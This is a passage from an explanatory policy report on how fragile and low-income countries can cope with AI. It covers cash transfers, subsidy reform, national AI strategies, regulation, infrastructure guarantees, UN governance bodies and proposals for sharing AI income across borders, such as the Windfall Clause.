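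Cash payments reach people with no savings. Even a very weak state can have a cash programme if others help to run it. In Somalia, the Baxnaano programme set out to pay 200,000 poor households $20 a month, mostly through mobile phones. The payments alone would cost $48 million a year. The World Bank supplied the money, and the UN's World Food Programme made the payments.

Deciding whom to help is difficult. The $30 million that would give 20,000 former call-centre workers half their pay for six months could instead give nearly 180,000 much poorer people $14 a month for a year. Helping the poorer group would relieve more hardship. But a government that fears protests by graduates may prefer to help the former call-centre workers, who are also easier to find.

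The World Bank recommends systems that pay people automatically when warning signs appear. In Niger, a programme that sent cash early in response to climate shocks raised people's consumption and income. For AI, the Bank suggests watching for a jump in unemployment claims in particular occupations, but few workers in fragile states can claim unemployment benefits. A sharp fall in foreign payments to outsourcing firms would be a better signal, since central banks already track them.

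The Bank calls the cost of wider protection "real but manageable", and suggests funding it with money shifted from subsidies for fuel, farming and fisheries. Cutting subsidies could be dangerous in a fragile state. When Nigeria ended its petrol subsidy in January 2012, mass protests forced the government to restore part of it within weeks. Starting cash payments before cutting subsidies would make the change easier for people to accept.

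### Do national AI strategies matter?

More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by June 2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. (Ethiopia also has one, but the World Bank had not classified it by income.) A strategy costs little to write. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) reviewed 20 African countries and found that over half had published or drafted one, but few had added budgets, laws or monitoring. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest, though Ethiopia's recent wars show that a country can have good AI policy without being stable.

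According to the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Rwanda is the only low-income country whose readiness for AI exceeds expectations, and it has an office for responsible AI and privacy laws that meet international standards. Readiness measures preparation, not whether anyone is better off. UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) still lists a shortage of AI specialists, fragmented data and high computing costs among the country's obstacles.

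Rwanda has also turned part of its policy into binding rules. *World Bank Says Rwanda Can Use Government Spending to Build Local AI* (Kamanzi, 2026) describes a ministerial order from February 2026 that lets public bodies present a problem, invite competing solutions and buy prototypes. The order removes heavy bid guarantees and strict requirements for previous experience, which had favoured large companies. In a more corrupt country, the same change could make it easier to give contracts to a minister's relatives.

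The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, written after a workshop with officials from 12 countries, suggests that where enforcement is weak, using existing laws is a better first step than writing new ones. In 2023 Kenya used its data protection law to suspend Worldcoin, a company that scanned people's irises, and Senegal's regulator stopped an employer from monitoring staff with facial recognition. But regulators need money, and in low-income countries 43 percent of data protection authorities strongly disagree that their budgets are adequate, compared with 15 percent in rich countries.

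Large companies can also threaten to leave. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might withdraw from the country. Nigeria's huge market gives it bargaining power, but Chad or South Sudan would have much less. Laws of this kind also do little to restrain a government that uses AI against its own citizens, unless the courts are independent enough to rule against it.

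### Cheap ways to gain more from AI

Some of the most useful measures don't require a strategy or a new regulator. In Malawi, which is on the OECD's list, a partnership between the World Bank and a national research network signed agreements with 15 media houses and government agencies. The agreements increased the supply of good recordings in Chichewa, the main local language, from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. The preliminary cost was under $10 an hour, or roughly $100,000 in total. Developers need recordings like these to build tools for people who can't read.

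Ordinary reliability matters too. In Mali, improving the reliability of an app for community health workers more than doubled their chance of completing their minimum number of home visits.

Data centres, power plants and broadband networks are much harder to finance in fragile states, because investors could lose everything in a war. Private insurers often exclude such losses. For a yearly fee, development banks can guarantee investors compensation if fighting destroys the project. War and civil disturbance made up 75 percent of the political risk insurance that international institutions issued in fragile states between 2010 and 2021. Guarantees have also helped foreign investment continue in Ukraine.

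A guarantee protects the investor's money but doesn't protect the electricity supply. If rebels destroy a power station, its owner is compensated, but the hospital it supplied still loses power. A guarantee also can't make a data centre viable if it has too few customers, so fragile states should usually seek guarantees for electricity and broadband first.

### Who speaks for fragile states?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make binding rules. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

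The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may come from the same country. The 61 contexts on the OECD's list would hold ten of the 40 seats if seats were allocated by population. The panel includes African researchers, but members don't represent their governments.

Fragile states have even less influence over AI initiatives outside the UN. The World Bank cites a 2024 UN study of seven major ones. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, had joined none.

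African governments have begun to coordinate on AI. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and 49 countries endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI in Kigali in April 2025. Regional bodies could share technical experts and computing power that small countries cannot afford alone. But the African Union suspends governments that seize power in coups, as it did with Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Sudan. Suspension discourages coups but excludes some of the most fragile states from the Union's decisions.

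Funding for building skills falls well short of ambitions. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a global fund of $3 billion, a one-time sum of about $1.40 per person in the OECD's 61 fragile contexts. The Kigali declaration proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund from public, private and charitable sources. That is about a third of the main donor countries' total aid in 2025, so governments should not base plans on it until the money arrives.

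### Sharing AI income across borders

If AI makes a few countries extremely rich, they could share some of the income. A national government can tax the winners and support the losers, but the World Bank points out that no established institution does this between countries on a large scale. The European Union does move large sums from richer members to poorer ones, but its members share a budget, a parliament and a court.

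*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In an illustrative version, a company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent.

World output is roughly $120 trillion. A company with profits of $240 billion would therefore pay only $1.2 billion. One with profits of $2.4 trillion, far more than any company has ever made, would pay about $250 billion, which is more than all the aid the main donors gave in 2025. A company risks little by making the promise while such profits seem unlikely, but one that earned them would have strong reasons to escape it.

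Taxes would be harder to escape, but governments have struggled to agree on them. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan to let governments tax more of the profits that the largest multinationals make from local customers. The treaty needed American ratification and has not come into force. It would also have raised little for countries with few paying customers. If two million people in the invented country each spent $20 a year on foreign AI services, a 3 percent tax on those sales would raise $1.2 million, a thirtieth of the tax it lost with its call centres.

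Even a successful agreement could leave fragile states with a small share. In August 2021 the IMF created $650 billion in reserve assets and distributed them according to members' quotas, which mostly reflect the size of their economies. Low-income countries received about $21 billion, or 3 percent. A fund that divided the money by population would help them far more, but the countries that contributed most would have to accept it.

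Money paid to a government could also make it less accountable, as oil revenue can. Direct payments to citizens would reduce this danger. In a large trial in rural Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) found that each dollar of cash given to poor households raised local economic activity by about $2.50, with very little inflation. But Kenya was largely at peace and had a good mobile payment system. In a war, militias might tax the recipients, and a government that controlled the list of recipients could leave out its opponents.
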